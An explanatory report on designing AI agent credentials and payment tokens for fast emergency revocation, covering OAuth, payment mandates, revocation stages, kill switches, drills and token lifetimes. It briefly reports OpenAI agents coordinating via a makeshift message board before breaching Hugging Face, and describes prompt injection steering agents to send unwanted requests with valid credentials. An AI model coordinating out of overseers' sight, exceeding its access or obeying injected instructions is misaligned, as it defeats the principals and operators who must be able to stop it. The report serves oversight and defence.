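# Designing AI agent credentials and payment tokens for emergency revocation

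## What an AI agent's credentials are and what revoking them can stop

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, updating a customer database or buying a concert ticket, and carries them out through outside services. Most of these services admit only callers that present a credential, a piece of data that shows who the caller is or what it may do. An issuer grants the credential, and a verifier, such as a merchant or an online service, checks it before acting on it. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and an agent platform is a company that runs agents for many principals.

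Revocation is the permanent withdrawal of a credential before it expires. Banks revoke lost cards, and employers revoke the accounts of people who leave. Agents work faster than people, and millions of them may run on the same model, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. Their credentials may have to be revoked within minutes, for a single agent or for every agent on a platform. The problem has drawn interest partly because OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 (Kovacs, *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

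### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation determines whether that requester may do a particular thing. Through delegation, a principal gives an agent part of their own authority under stated conditions. Suppose an employee sets an agent to book economy flights. The airline's system may correctly authenticate the agent but should still refuse its request for a first-class seat, because the employee never delegated the authority to buy one.

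*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for the request it is making. This happens in practice through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. The agent then sends a request its principal never wanted, with genuine credentials attached, and a verifier that checks only the credentials lets it through. Revoking the credentials stops the next such request even if nobody has found the hidden text.

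The fullest account of how these ideas apply to agents is *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. A service dealing with an agent has to recognise both the agent software and the user, and record what the user agreed to delegate. This is usually done with OAuth, a standard under which the user logs in at an authorisation server and approves a set of permissions. The server then gives the agent an access token, a string that lets its holder use the service within those permissions for a set time. South judges that this works well inside one company, where a single administrator controls the logins and the tools, but less well when agents work across organisations, run unattended for hours or pass tasks to other agents. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of delegation between agents.

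### One purchase, credential by credential

A user tells an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and does not want to be asked again. This example uses parts of two published designs. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification for purchases by agents, and Visa Intelligent Commerce is the card network's service for them. A real purchase may use only some of these parts.

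The user first adds a card. The agent platform, registered as a token requestor, then asks for a payment token, which Visa issues as the token service provider. A payment token is a substitute for the card number, and this one works only for purchases by that agent. Before the token can be used, the card issuer (the user's bank) may require proof that the cardholder is present, such as a one-time code. The user also sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key on their own device that a fingerprint or face scan can unlock. According to Visa, the platform then stores only the token, not the card number.

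The agent then drafts the user's instruction, called a mandate, which records what the agent may buy, within what limits and until when. AP2 does not let the agent collect the user's signature, so ordinary code with no language model in it shows the user the limits on a separate screen and signs the mandate once the user approves. The mandate has two linked parts, one for the merchant about the goods and one for the payment companies about the money. Both contain the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent time to finish.

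The agent then identifies itself to shops with an identity key. It signs each request with a private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how the merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests the signature against it. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes a similar scheme at Mastercard, which registers and verifies agents before they may pay. Merchants in that scheme can leave the signature check to their content delivery network, the company that serves their web pages. If the agent also needs the user's loyalty account, or an old order confirmation in the user's mailbox to find the right size, it presents an access token to each of those services.

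The price falls to $95. The merchant signs the final basket, and the agent uses its own key to sign a mandate for exactly that basket. The agent sends the payment part of the mandate to the credential provider, which in AP2 is the firm, such as a wallet provider, that supplies the user's payment details. The provider compares the purchase with the limits the user signed and returns a payment credential. In Visa's version, the credential covers one amount at one merchant, and Visa later checks that the merchant's request for payment matches it. The merchant compares the basket with the user's limits, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this basket. The card issuer then approves or declines the charge.

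| Credential | Who issues it | Who checks it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key | The agent platform, which registers it with a body such as a card network | The merchant or its content delivery network; the card network | The platform, or the body that keeps the register |
| Access token | The authorisation server of the service, after the user consents | The service, or a gateway in front of it | The authorisation server, often at the request of the user or the platform |
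| Payment token | The token service provider, with the card issuer's agreement | The token service provider and the card issuer | The token service provider, at the request of the card issuer or the platform |
| Mandate | The user, by signing, or a platform that verifiers trust to sign for the user | The merchant for the goods; the credential provider, card network and payment processor for the money | The user, if the verifiers have a way to learn of it |

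No name appears in every row of the last column. A user who cancels the shoe instruction with Visa stops the payment, but the agent can still access the mailbox. Stopping the agent altogether requires separate orders to several issuers, or one order that someone has arranged in advance for all of them to follow.

Identity keys also differ in how many agents they cover. South describes Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard Mastercard uses for signing web requests, as a way for a website to authenticate the agent platform. If all of a platform's agents sign with the platform's key, revoking that key blocks all of them from every site that requires a signature. To stop only one agent, the platform needs a key or token that belongs to that agent alone.

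### Why borrowed credentials are hard to revoke

Many agents have none of this and log in as the user. Both then use the same account and password, so the service cannot tell which clicks came from a person. South calls this impersonation. Separating the agent's actions from the user's is hardest when the agent operates a web browser as a person would, and South considers it nearly impossible in that case.

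Such an agent has no credential of its own to revoke, so an order to stop it has to be applied to the user's credential. The service can change the password, but this also locks out the user. It can end the agent's login session, but an agent that still has the password will log in again. If the agent is using the user's card number, the card issuer can block the card, but this also stops the user's payments for groceries and subscriptions.

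South's remedy is a token that identifies both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that received it. A verifier can then refuse that agent when it acts for that user, while still serving the user. The service's logs also record which of the two took each action.

Companies have the same problem internally when several programs share one service account, a login made for software. Disabling the account to stop one agent also stops every other program that relies on it.

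Agents with their own credentials were still a minority in 2026. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by the software company Postman. About a third of the companies give every agent its own identity. Three in ten respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other program, and about four in ten have not worked out how agent credentials should function. Only 9% have a process for retiring an agent. Experience with agents does not seem to make companies less likely to let them share credentials. Companies that design their APIs before the software around them run more agents, yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that do not work this way at all.

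A smaller survey, of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, had similar results. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 36% of organisations give an agent a dedicated identity, 43% use a shared or generic service account, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. The figures overlap because many organisations do several of these. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, the vendor Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it is reassuring that the results agree with those from Postman's much larger sample.

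Verified identity is rarer still on the public web. Arkose Labs, a security company, judged most of the agent sessions it observed to be legitimate, and found that 97.7% of those carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented. The figure, reported in a contributed article, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), depends on how the company classifies traffic, but even a large error would leave most agents unidentified.

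The credentials that agents do hold tend to be secrets that anyone can copy and use, with far more access than the task requires, according to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes keys that stay inside hardware. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is developing common specifications for agent payments from Google's AP2 and a companion framework for recording a user's consent, which Mastercard contributed. Several groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, were still discussing how to identify agents at its most recent meeting, according to Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026).

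### What revocation leaves untouched

Revocation changes what verifiers accept, but the agent keeps running and can still use whatever needs no credential, including files and programs on its own machine. Whoever controls the computers has to stop it separately. According to Help Net Security, organisations in the January survey most often cut an agent off by disabling its identity or revoking its active session tokens, but a large share reported shutting down the computing environment it ran in. A small portion had no means of revocation.

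Revoking a credential also does not reverse anything the agent has already done with it. An email stays sent, and a merchant that has shipped the shoes will want to be paid for them. The user can seek a refund or dispute the charge, and the signed mandates and receipts may help to show what the user approved, but these are separate procedures with their own deadlines. Some actions are only partly complete when the revocation order arrives. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a message that an agent queued under an approval the user later withdrew. Another agent may continue a task after the first has changed its plan, and a stored copy of a document remains readable after the agent loses access to the original. Checking credentials only at the start of a job misses all of these cases.

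Revocation works best against an agent that still depends on credentials somebody knowingly gave it. If the agent is using a stolen password or token, revoking its own tokens doesn't stop that access. Somebody must first discover which credential it stole, and revoking that credential interrupts its rightful owner. An agent that gets in through a software flaw or reads public pages presents no credential to revoke.

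Even there, revocation can be incomplete. South distinguishes revoking an agent's current credentials from removing its identity, because an agent that stays registered also keeps its trust relationships. If the authorisation server still recognises the agent, it may issue a new token an hour after cancelling the old one. An emergency order therefore has to stop renewals as well as cancel existing credentials.

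### A platform with ten million agents

To illustrate the scale, suppose a platform runs 10 million active agents, each for a different principal and each acting once a minute. An act is any request that needs a credential, from opening a calendar to paying a merchant. Together the agents perform about 167,000 acts a second, or 14.4 billion a day. Worldwide, 100,000 verifiers accept their credentials. If the traffic were spread evenly, each verifier would handle 100 acts a minute. Real traffic would be concentrated at a few large services, and many small ones would rarely receive a request from an agent.

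The revocation window is the time from the order to revoke until the last verifier refuses the credential. A five-minute window allows a single agent at most five more acts. Across the whole platform, it allows up to 50 million, or about 25 million if verifiers stop accepting the credentials at a steady rate during the window. Most of those acts would be harmless even in a real emergency, because a fault seldom affects everything an agent does. If a platform-wide order is given by mistake, 10 million principals lose their agents, and verifiers refuse 10 million legitimate requests for every minute the order remains in effect.

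## Setting the target and checking that revocation has finished

A usable revocation requirement specifies the credentials an order covers, the longest acceptable revocation window, the share of verifiers that must refuse the credentials by an earlier deadline, and the proof that they refused them. Nobody can check a target of "immediate" revocation, because the word sets no deadline.

The law on automated trading offers a model for setting the target. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of EU rules for investment firms, requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that record, it could only cancel everything. An agent platform needs a similar index that links each agent, principal and model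 version to every credential involved, including those issued by other companies. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), said that firms must be able to pull any or all orders at once but need not link their systems to a single button. A platform with 100,000 verifiers also needs a time limit in seconds and a form of proof that revocation has finished, neither of which the rule specifies.

For the platform with 10 million agents, the requirement could read:

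> Within 5 minutes of a revocation order, the verifiers that together handle 99% of the affected agents' requests refuse every access token, payment token and mandate the order covers, and every identity key that only those agents use. All verifiers do so within 60 minutes of the order. The platform holds a dated receipt from each verifier, and test requests sent after each deadline confirm the refusals.

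If the order covers every agent, the remaining 1% of traffic allows up to 100,000 acts a minute. Over the last 55 minutes, that is up to 5.5 million acts, in addition to those in the first 5 minutes. If the share were 95% instead of 99%, the remaining 5% would allow up to 27.5 million acts over the same 55 minutes.

The share should be measured in requests, not verifiers. A platform that reached 99% of its verifiers would still miss 1,000 of them. If those included the largest email and payment services, which together handle half the traffic, agents could still perform 5 million acts a minute.

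The window doesn't include the time people spend noticing a problem and deciding what to do. That delay may well be longer and needs its own target.

### Six stages from the order to the last effect

A revocation notice usually passes through several computers, and a later step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path into six stages. Its verifiers are gateways, programs that allow or refuse each call an agent makes to its tools. A receiver gets notices from the issuer's side and forwards them to the gateways it serves.

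| Stage | What has happened | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer's own records |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in a lasting queue | The sender's queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The reply to the sender |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the notice and stored it | The receiver's database |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the instruction to refuse | A receipt from each gateway |
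| C5 | No forbidden action takes effect through any gateway during a stated period | The files, databases or accounts the agent would have changed |

Let e be the authority being withdrawn, G(e) the set of gateways that might accept it, and W the observation period. Revocation is complete when C0(e) holds and, for every gateway g in G(e), both C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W) hold. C1 to C3 are not in the definition because they only show progress.

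Evidence up to C3 cannot establish that a revocation succeeded, because two revocations can have identical records from C0 to C3 but different outcomes. In the first, every gateway gets the instruction and refuses all calls. In the second, the link from a receiver to one gateway fails, and that gateway lets a call through because it still has the old permission in memory. Anyone who sees only the records up to C3 must give the same answer in both cases. "Complete" is wrong for the second, and any other answer fails to certify the first. Telling them apart requires evidence from C4 and C5, or a stronger guarantee, such as gateways that fail closed when they lose contact.

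Liu and colleagues then built the second case on 16 rented cloud machines, running eight gateways and two receivers that served four gateways each. Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server, sent the revocation notices. After each revocation, a test program made 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database row if a gateway let it through. In the fault condition, a firewall rule blocked only the traffic from one receiver to its four gateways.

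That receiver accepted the notice and stored it, so the record showed no fault up to C3. But its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, or 49.78% of the 225, and every one took effect. The other four gateways refused their 113 calls. When the team removed the firewall rule, all eight gateways refused every call. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines.

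The percentage follows from the experiment's design, since the team had assigned 112 calls to the gateways it was going to cut off. As Liu and colleagues state, it does not measure how often such faults occur in practice. The experiment does show that ordinary software can report a revocation as delivered while half the gateways do not act on it. It also shows that retrying can miss such a fault, because Keycloak treated the notice as delivered once the receiver acknowledged it, and had nothing left to resend. A sender that retries until it has a receipt from every gateway would have caught the fault.

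### The test with a live agent

Replayed calls cannot show how an agent reacts to losing access, so the team repeated the test with an existing, unmodified agent running on gpt-4.1-mini. The agent worked on ten file and database tasks. The team revoked its credentials just after its first tool call, before it saw the result, and it could then retry, change tools or give up.

When delivery worked, the agent made 31 further calls in 20 runs, but the gateways refused them all and nothing changed. With the fault, it made 344 in 20 runs. All of them got through, and 145 changed a file or a database. The totals differ partly because an agent whose calls are refused soon stops trying, while one that still has access carries on with its task, so the totals do not measure how much harm revocation prevents per call.

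The test has other substantial limits. It used one model, ten tasks and one machine, and only 4 of the 60 runs passed the benchmark's own check of the finished task. In five of the runs compared, the agent made no calls after the revocation. The test also can't show whether a more capable agent would do more with access it should have lost, or look harder for another way in after a refusal.

### What counts as proof

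According to Liu and colleagues, a completion report should list the gateways it covers, tie each receipt to a particular gateway and revocation, and state which calls were monitored, how, and for how long. Their monitoring program returns one of four verdicts: complete within those bounds, partly enforced, undecided for lack of evidence, or violated. A late receipt cannot reverse a verdict of violated. They compared the program with simpler rules on eight constructed cases, in only one of which revocation was complete. Treating C3 as completion gave seven false reports of success, and treating C4 that way gave five. Because they chose the cases to expose such errors, these counts illustrate the problem but do not estimate error rates.

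A report covers only the gateways on its list. If a company forgot to list one, the agent can continue to operate through it even though the report is accurate.

Storing receipts also takes time. The monitor took 3.8 seconds to store 1,024 of them one after another. At that rate, 100,000 receipts would take a little over six minutes, longer than the five-minute deadline in the example. A large platform would therefore have to store them in batches.

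Evidence for C5 is harder to get on the open web, where a platform cannot inspect every merchant's records. The platform can instead send harmless test requests with revoked credentials to verifiers chosen at random in proportion to their traffic. If all 299 such requests are refused, the platform can be 95% confident that verifiers handling at least 99% of traffic refuse revoked credentials, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. This checks the five-minute target but not the later one, which applies to every verifier.

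A message that the agent itself has stopped is weaker evidence. Khan (2026) tested six popular agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop* and found that their pause, cancel and timeout commands did not reliably prevent further actions.

### A kill switch with several parts

A "kill switch" for an agent can require several manual steps. In March 2026 Okta, a large supplier of login systems, announced one that could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent strayed from its task. Okta's support article describes a slower procedure. Nothing triggers the kill switch automatically, so an administrator has to disable the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but those it already holds work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them as well.

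That makes four actions, and revocation is incomplete if any of them is missed. If the tokens last an hour and the administrator forgets the fourth action, an agent that acts once a minute can act about 60 more times. The third can also stop other agents from getting new tokens if they depend on the same authorisation server. Human users' tokens present the same problem. Okta's *using the logout endpoint and revoking user tokens* explains that logging someone out ends the session, but tokens already issued stay valid until they expire or someone makes a separate call to revoke them.

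Okta has since shortened the procedure for some agents. Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Okta's notes for a preview release of December 2, 2026. In that release, deactivating an agent makes Okta's Agent Gateway refuse the agent's requests, "usually within seconds". This works only for agents linked to the gateway and requests that pass through it. According to Okta's help page, deactivation does not affect the agent's credentials. A service that accepts the agent's tokens directly may therefore keep accepting them.

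In November, Okta (2026) also added a log entry for each request the gateway refuses because the agent was deactivated after receiving its token. The entry is good evidence of C4 at that gateway, but a missing entry proves little because an agent that has sent no requests produces none. For proof, an administrator has to send a request with the old token and look for the refusal.

### When to suspend on suspicion

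Revocation that works within minutes is of little use if people wait for certainty before ordering it. Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real and harmful, C the cost of a needless stop, and H the harm that stopping now would avoid. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected cost of pH. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

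p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a needless stop of the whole platform costs $2 million in lost business and a real fault would do $50 million of harm. The threshold is 2/52, or 3.8%. At that probability, 25 out of 26 stops would be needless and would together cost $50 million, the same as the harm avoided in the one case where the fault was real.

Both inputs are guesses, and the threshold depends heavily on them. It is 16.7% with H at $10 million and 0.4% with H at $500 million. It also depends on whether the stop works. If half the gateways fail to apply the stop, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and the harm is spread evenly across the gateways, the stop avoids only $25 million of harm and the threshold rises to 7.4%.

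Suspension is preferable to revocation because it has a lower C. After a mistaken suspension, the platform lifts the order and the agents continue with the same credentials. After a mistaken revocation, issuers have to replace the credentials, and many users may have to consent again. If that raised the cost of a mistake to $20 million, the threshold for revocation would be 28.6%. At any probability between 3.8% and 28.6%, the platform should suspend but not yet revoke. Once a suspension takes effect, revoking the same credentials usually prevents little further harm, so investigators can take time to find out what happened. If an attacker may be able to lift the suspension, however, revocation is worth its cost much sooner.

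Narrowing the order lowers C further. If investigators can trace the fault to 100,000 of the 10 million agents, a needless stop costs about $20,000 and the threshold falls to 0.04%. MuleSoft, which sells a kill switch for agents, lets operators stop a single request, a session, one agent or everything a customer runs. The company argues that reversible stops make it rational to act early, and estimates that a false alarm causes a few seconds of downtime. That estimate is for its own product and leaves out the time people need to decide that the alarm was false.

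Some companies match their response to the fault. In an interview reported by Anthony (2026) in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, Bhakti Pitre of the software company ServiceNow suggests pausing and investigating an agent that has only stopped producing results. Pitre would "pull the plug" on an agent that is allowed to offer 10% discounts but is offering 100% after a prompt injection.

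The formula treats each decision separately, but a platform that stopped all its agents every week on a 4% suspicion would soon lose customers. Each needless stop erodes trust and makes the next one more harmful, so C should include some of that lost trust. C also grows for as long as the suspension lasts, so a suspension order should set a time when someone must decide whether to continue it.

### Running a drill

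Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, already have to rehearse mass revocation. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where they set common standards with browser makers, requires each authority to maintain a mass revocation plan and test it every year. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* also requires each authority to state publicly that it does this and learns from the results, though it need not publish the plan.

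Opinions differed on how realistic the test should be. Wilson (2024), in *MRSP 3.0*, invited comments on a draft Mozilla rule that would have required each certificate authority to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. Pedro Fuentes replied that customers would lose working certificates purely by chance, and called the idea "harsh, but doable". The template *Mass Revocation Incident Preparation and Testing Plan* allows simulations, discussion exercises and controlled test environments instead.

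A discussion exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may order a revocation, but it would not have found the blocked link in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where every message looked normal. An agent platform can run a live test without harming customers by creating test agents with real credentials of every type and small spending limits, and spreading them across its gateways and a sample of outside verifiers.

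Someone outside the response team then triggers the drill without warning. The first order should cover one test agent, and the second should cover all of them. For the third, engineers should cut the link between one receiver and its gateways to see whether anyone notices. The test agents keep sending requests throughout and try to renew their tokens. Queued work and tasks handed to other agents need separate test cases.

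| What to log | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Times of the first alert, the order and the issuer's record | The team misses its target for giving the order |
| The receipt from each verifier | A receipt is missing at the final deadline |
| Each test request, and the records of the service it was sent to | An action takes effect after that verifier's deadline, even if the verifier had sent a receipt |
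| Attempts to renew tokens | An issuer grants a new token after the order |
| Requests from agents the order does not cover | A verifier refuses one because of the order |
| The completion report while the link is cut | The report gives the revocation as complete |

All these times must come from synchronized clocks. Liu and colleagues kept theirs within 10 milliseconds of each other. The drill should end by restoring the test agents, since a team may hesitate to order a suspension if it has never lifted one. A yearly drill is too rare for a platform that often adds gateways, so each new gateway should have to reject a revoked test credential before it handles real requests.

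## Choosing how long a credential lasts and what it allows

A revocation notice has to reach every verifier, and some notices will fail to arrive. Expiry works without a notice because the issuer writes an end time into the credential and each verifier checks it against its own clock. A credential that nobody renews therefore stops working everywhere. A shorter lifetime gives an agent less time to use a revoked credential when a notice fails, but it also requires more renewals and makes agents lose access sooner when the issuer breaks down.

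### Access tokens and refresh tokens

OAuth systems often pair an access token that lasts minutes or hours with a refresh token that lasts days or months. The agent presents the refresh token only to the authorisation server, which returns a new access token. To withdraw the agent's authority, the server refuses the next refresh, and the agent's last access token soon expires. The services do not need to be notified of the revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests access tokens that last about five minutes for this purpose, although this causes a short delay whenever an agent has to refresh.

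Like revocation, expiry does not stop jobs that no longer check the token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that expiry also does not end other tokens the agent obtained with the first one. Those jobs and tokens therefore need their own end times.

### How much a shorter lifetime gains

Suppose a revocation notice takes d minutes to reach the verifiers that handle a share s of requests, and never reaches the other verifiers. The issuer stops renewals immediately. Access tokens last L minutes, and their ages are spread evenly between zero and L.

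Where the notice arrives, a token works until the notice comes or the token expires, whichever is first. On average that is d − d²/2L minutes, because a few tokens expire before the notice comes. Where it never arrives, a token works for another L/2 minutes on average. As long as d is no greater than L, the mean remaining authority is therefore:

s(d − d²/2L) + (1 − s)L/2

With s = 0.95 and d = 1, this gives 2.44 minutes of remaining authority for hour-long tokens and 0.98 minutes for five-minute tokens. If 10 million agents each act once a minute, they would take about 24.4 million actions in that time with hour-long tokens and 9.8 million with five-minute tokens. With hour-long tokens, the 5% of requests that go to verifiers the revocation hasn't reached account for 61% of the remaining authority.

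Shorter lifetimes help far more when the revocation instruction fails to reach many gateways. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a blocked link kept the instruction from half the gateways. At s = 0.5, the mean is 15.5 minutes for hour-long tokens and 1.7 minutes for five-minute tokens.

| Token lifetime | Mean authority left if 95% of verifiers, by traffic, get the notice after 1 minute | The same if 50% get it | Renewals a second for 10 million agents | Agents without a valid token after a 15-minute issuer outage |
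|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2.44 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 2,800 | 25% |
| 30 minutes | 1.68 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 5,600 | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 1.29 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 11,000 | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 0.98 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 33,000 | 100% |

The renewal figures assume one access token per agent. An agent with separate tokens for five services would need five times as many renewals.

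The outage column understates the difference, because agents with five-minute tokens also lose access earlier. Over a 15-minute outage, verifiers would refuse about 19 million legitimate acts with hour-long tokens and 125 million with five-minute tokens, a difference of 106 million. If 95% of verifiers get the revocation notice, the shorter lifetime prevents about 15 million unwanted acts per platform-wide revocation. If outages and revocations are equally common, five-minute tokens are then worthwhile only if preventing one unwanted act justifies refusing about seven legitimate ones. If only half the verifiers get the notice, the shorter lifetime prevents 138 million unwanted acts, and the threshold falls below one legitimate act refused per unwanted act prevented.

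Renewing early makes outages less damaging. *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), from the nonprofit web certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, advises renewing after about two-thirds of the lifetime. An agent with an hour-long token would then have at least 20 minutes left when an outage began, so a 15-minute outage would stop no agents. Renewals would rise to about 4,200 a second, and mean remaining authority would rise from 2.44 to 2.95 minutes because agents would hold newer tokens. A five-minute token would still expire during the same outage, even if renewed early.

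If the notice usually arrives, a 15-minute lifetime is a reasonable compromise. It provides nearly four-fifths of the benefit of five-minute tokens with a third of the renewals. A platform can also set lifetimes by risk, with five minutes for a token that can spend money or delete files and an hour for one that reads a calendar. In an outage, the riskier work then stops first because its tokens expire sooner.

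### Web certificates are also getting shorter

Browsers refuse a website's certificate after its expiry date. In April 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 authorities voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five authorities abstained and none opposed. The maximum falls to 200 days for certificates issued from March 15, 2026, to 100 days from March 15, 2027, and to 47 days from March 15, 2029 (Helme, *shorter certificates are coming*).

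The ballot's argument is based partly on the weaknesses of revocation. Checking whether a certificate is still valid can slow down a page or fail, and authorities do not consistently revoke certificates on time, even when the rules set a deadline. By contrast, the ballot calls browsers' enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

Let's Encrypt will cut its default certificate lifetime from 90 days to 64 on February 10, 2027, and to 45 in 2028. It already offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. If a thief copies a website's private key and no browser learns of the revocation, the site stays exposed for another 45 days on average with a 90-day certificate, and for 80 hours with a 160-hour one. The 160-hour certificates remain optional because, according to Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, many subscribers have not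 fully automated renewal or are not comfortable with so short a lifetime.

Even a six-day certificate lasts about 1,700 times as long as a five-minute token. The web's experience is good evidence for relying on expiry where revocation often fails, but it doesn't show whether an issuer could renew 10 million credentials every few minutes. An agent platform does have the advantage of being able to automate renewal before it admits its first agent.

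### Heartbeats instead of separate renewals

Very short lifetimes are burdensome because every agent has to renew separately. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) proposes keeping a whole group of agents authorised through a single message that the group's parent, the agent that launched the others, signs at regular intervals.

1. The parent creates a key for each new agent and issues a credential that ties the agent to the parent's own signing key.
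2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs the number of the current 10-second interval. This signature is the heartbeat, and the parent sends the same one to all its agents.
3. When an agent makes a request, it attaches the latest heartbeat and signs it together with a random challenge from the verifier.
4. The verifier works out the current interval from its own clock and refuses a heartbeat more than three intervals old. It also checks both signatures and the tie between agent and parent.

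The verifier needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can do all this without a network connection. Once the parent stops signing, its agents lose access within a fixed time:

Wz ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

Wz is the longest time an agent can keep working after the parent stops. Wmax is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the verifier's. With Wmax at 30 seconds, Δh at 10 seconds and accurate clocks, the worst case is 40 seconds. The extra 10 seconds arise because verifiers count whole intervals. They accept a heartbeat from interval 100 until interval 103 ends, 40 seconds after interval 100 began. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings.

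In a test with GPT-4o-mini, Deochake arranged 49 agents in four levels, with settings meant to cut off access within 20 seconds of the top agent stopping. The other 48 agents all lost access within 16.0 seconds. In a second test, five agents with hour-long tokens made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds after their parent stopped, and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds before stopping. The checks added 0.71% to the agents' task time. In one three-level test, a refusal came after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit. The experiments were small, and Deochake did not test the scheme on real networks that span several regions.

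The scheme fails if someone steals the parent's signing key. The thief can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and the only remedy is to tell every verifier to stop trusting the key. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware so that nobody can copy it. But a compromised parent that is still running could keep using the hardware to sign heartbeats, so the operator needs a way to disable signing that doesn't depend on the parent.

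A verifier whose clock is 30 seconds behind may accept an agent for 70 seconds, and one whose clock is ahead may refuse agents that are still authorised.

If no heartbeat gets through for 40 seconds, every agent in the group stops, as it would after revocation. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, verifiers wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests, but a broken link would block every heartbeat. The parent can sign heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection, but agents that hold five minutes of these heartbeats can also keep working for up to five minutes after the parent stops.

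Revoking a single agent is less certain than revoking the group. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that agent, but all its agents receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded agent could get a copy from another. Naming the recipient in each heartbeat would prevent this. At the signing speed Deochake measured, a parent with 10,000 agents would need about half a second of computing time every 10 seconds to sign a separate heartbeat for each.

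### Counting uses as well as minutes

A five-minute token lets an agent that acts once a minute take five actions, but one that acts 100 times a second can take 30,000. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, therefore proposes tokens that expire after a set number of uses. In one simulation, an agent performing 100 operations per time step completed 6,000 operations after revocation with a token that lasted 60 steps, and 50 with a token limited to 50 uses. Both results follow from the settings, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how a working system would behave. In a simulation of a bank's agents, which acted more slowly, the use limit did slightly worse than the time limit, with an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations against 29.9.

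An issuer can apply both limits and have the token expire at whichever comes first. If a token lasts five minutes or 50 uses, the use limit affects only agents that act more than 10 times a minute. Renewal after every 50 operations adds about 2% overhead in Parakhin's model, and renewal after every 10 adds 10%.

Somebody also has to keep the count of uses where the agent cannot change it. A single gateway can do this easily, but 100,000 separate verifiers would have to share a counter and contact it before each action. As Parakhin acknowledges, an attacker with 50 uses can also choose the 50 most harmful ones.

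### Making a stolen token useless

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it, and copies can leak easily. API keys work the same way, and according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many frameworks guide developers to store them unencrypted in the settings of the computer that runs the agent. Key binding makes a copied token useless to anyone who lacks the matching private key.

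*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard method for doing this for individual web requests. The agent's software creates a key pair and signs its request for a token, and the authorisation server ties the new token to the public key. For every later request, the agent signs a new proof that covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service refuses the request unless the proof is valid and its key matches the token's. The authorisation server can also tie refresh tokens to the key, which matters more because a stolen refresh token can yield new access tokens for months.

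Mutual TLS achieves the same result through the encrypted connection. The agent's software proves its identity with a certificate when it connects, and the service accepts the token only from the holder of that certificate. This suits servers that a company manages itself. Fett and colleagues designed DPoP for cases where mutual TLS is impractical, such as applications that run in a browser.

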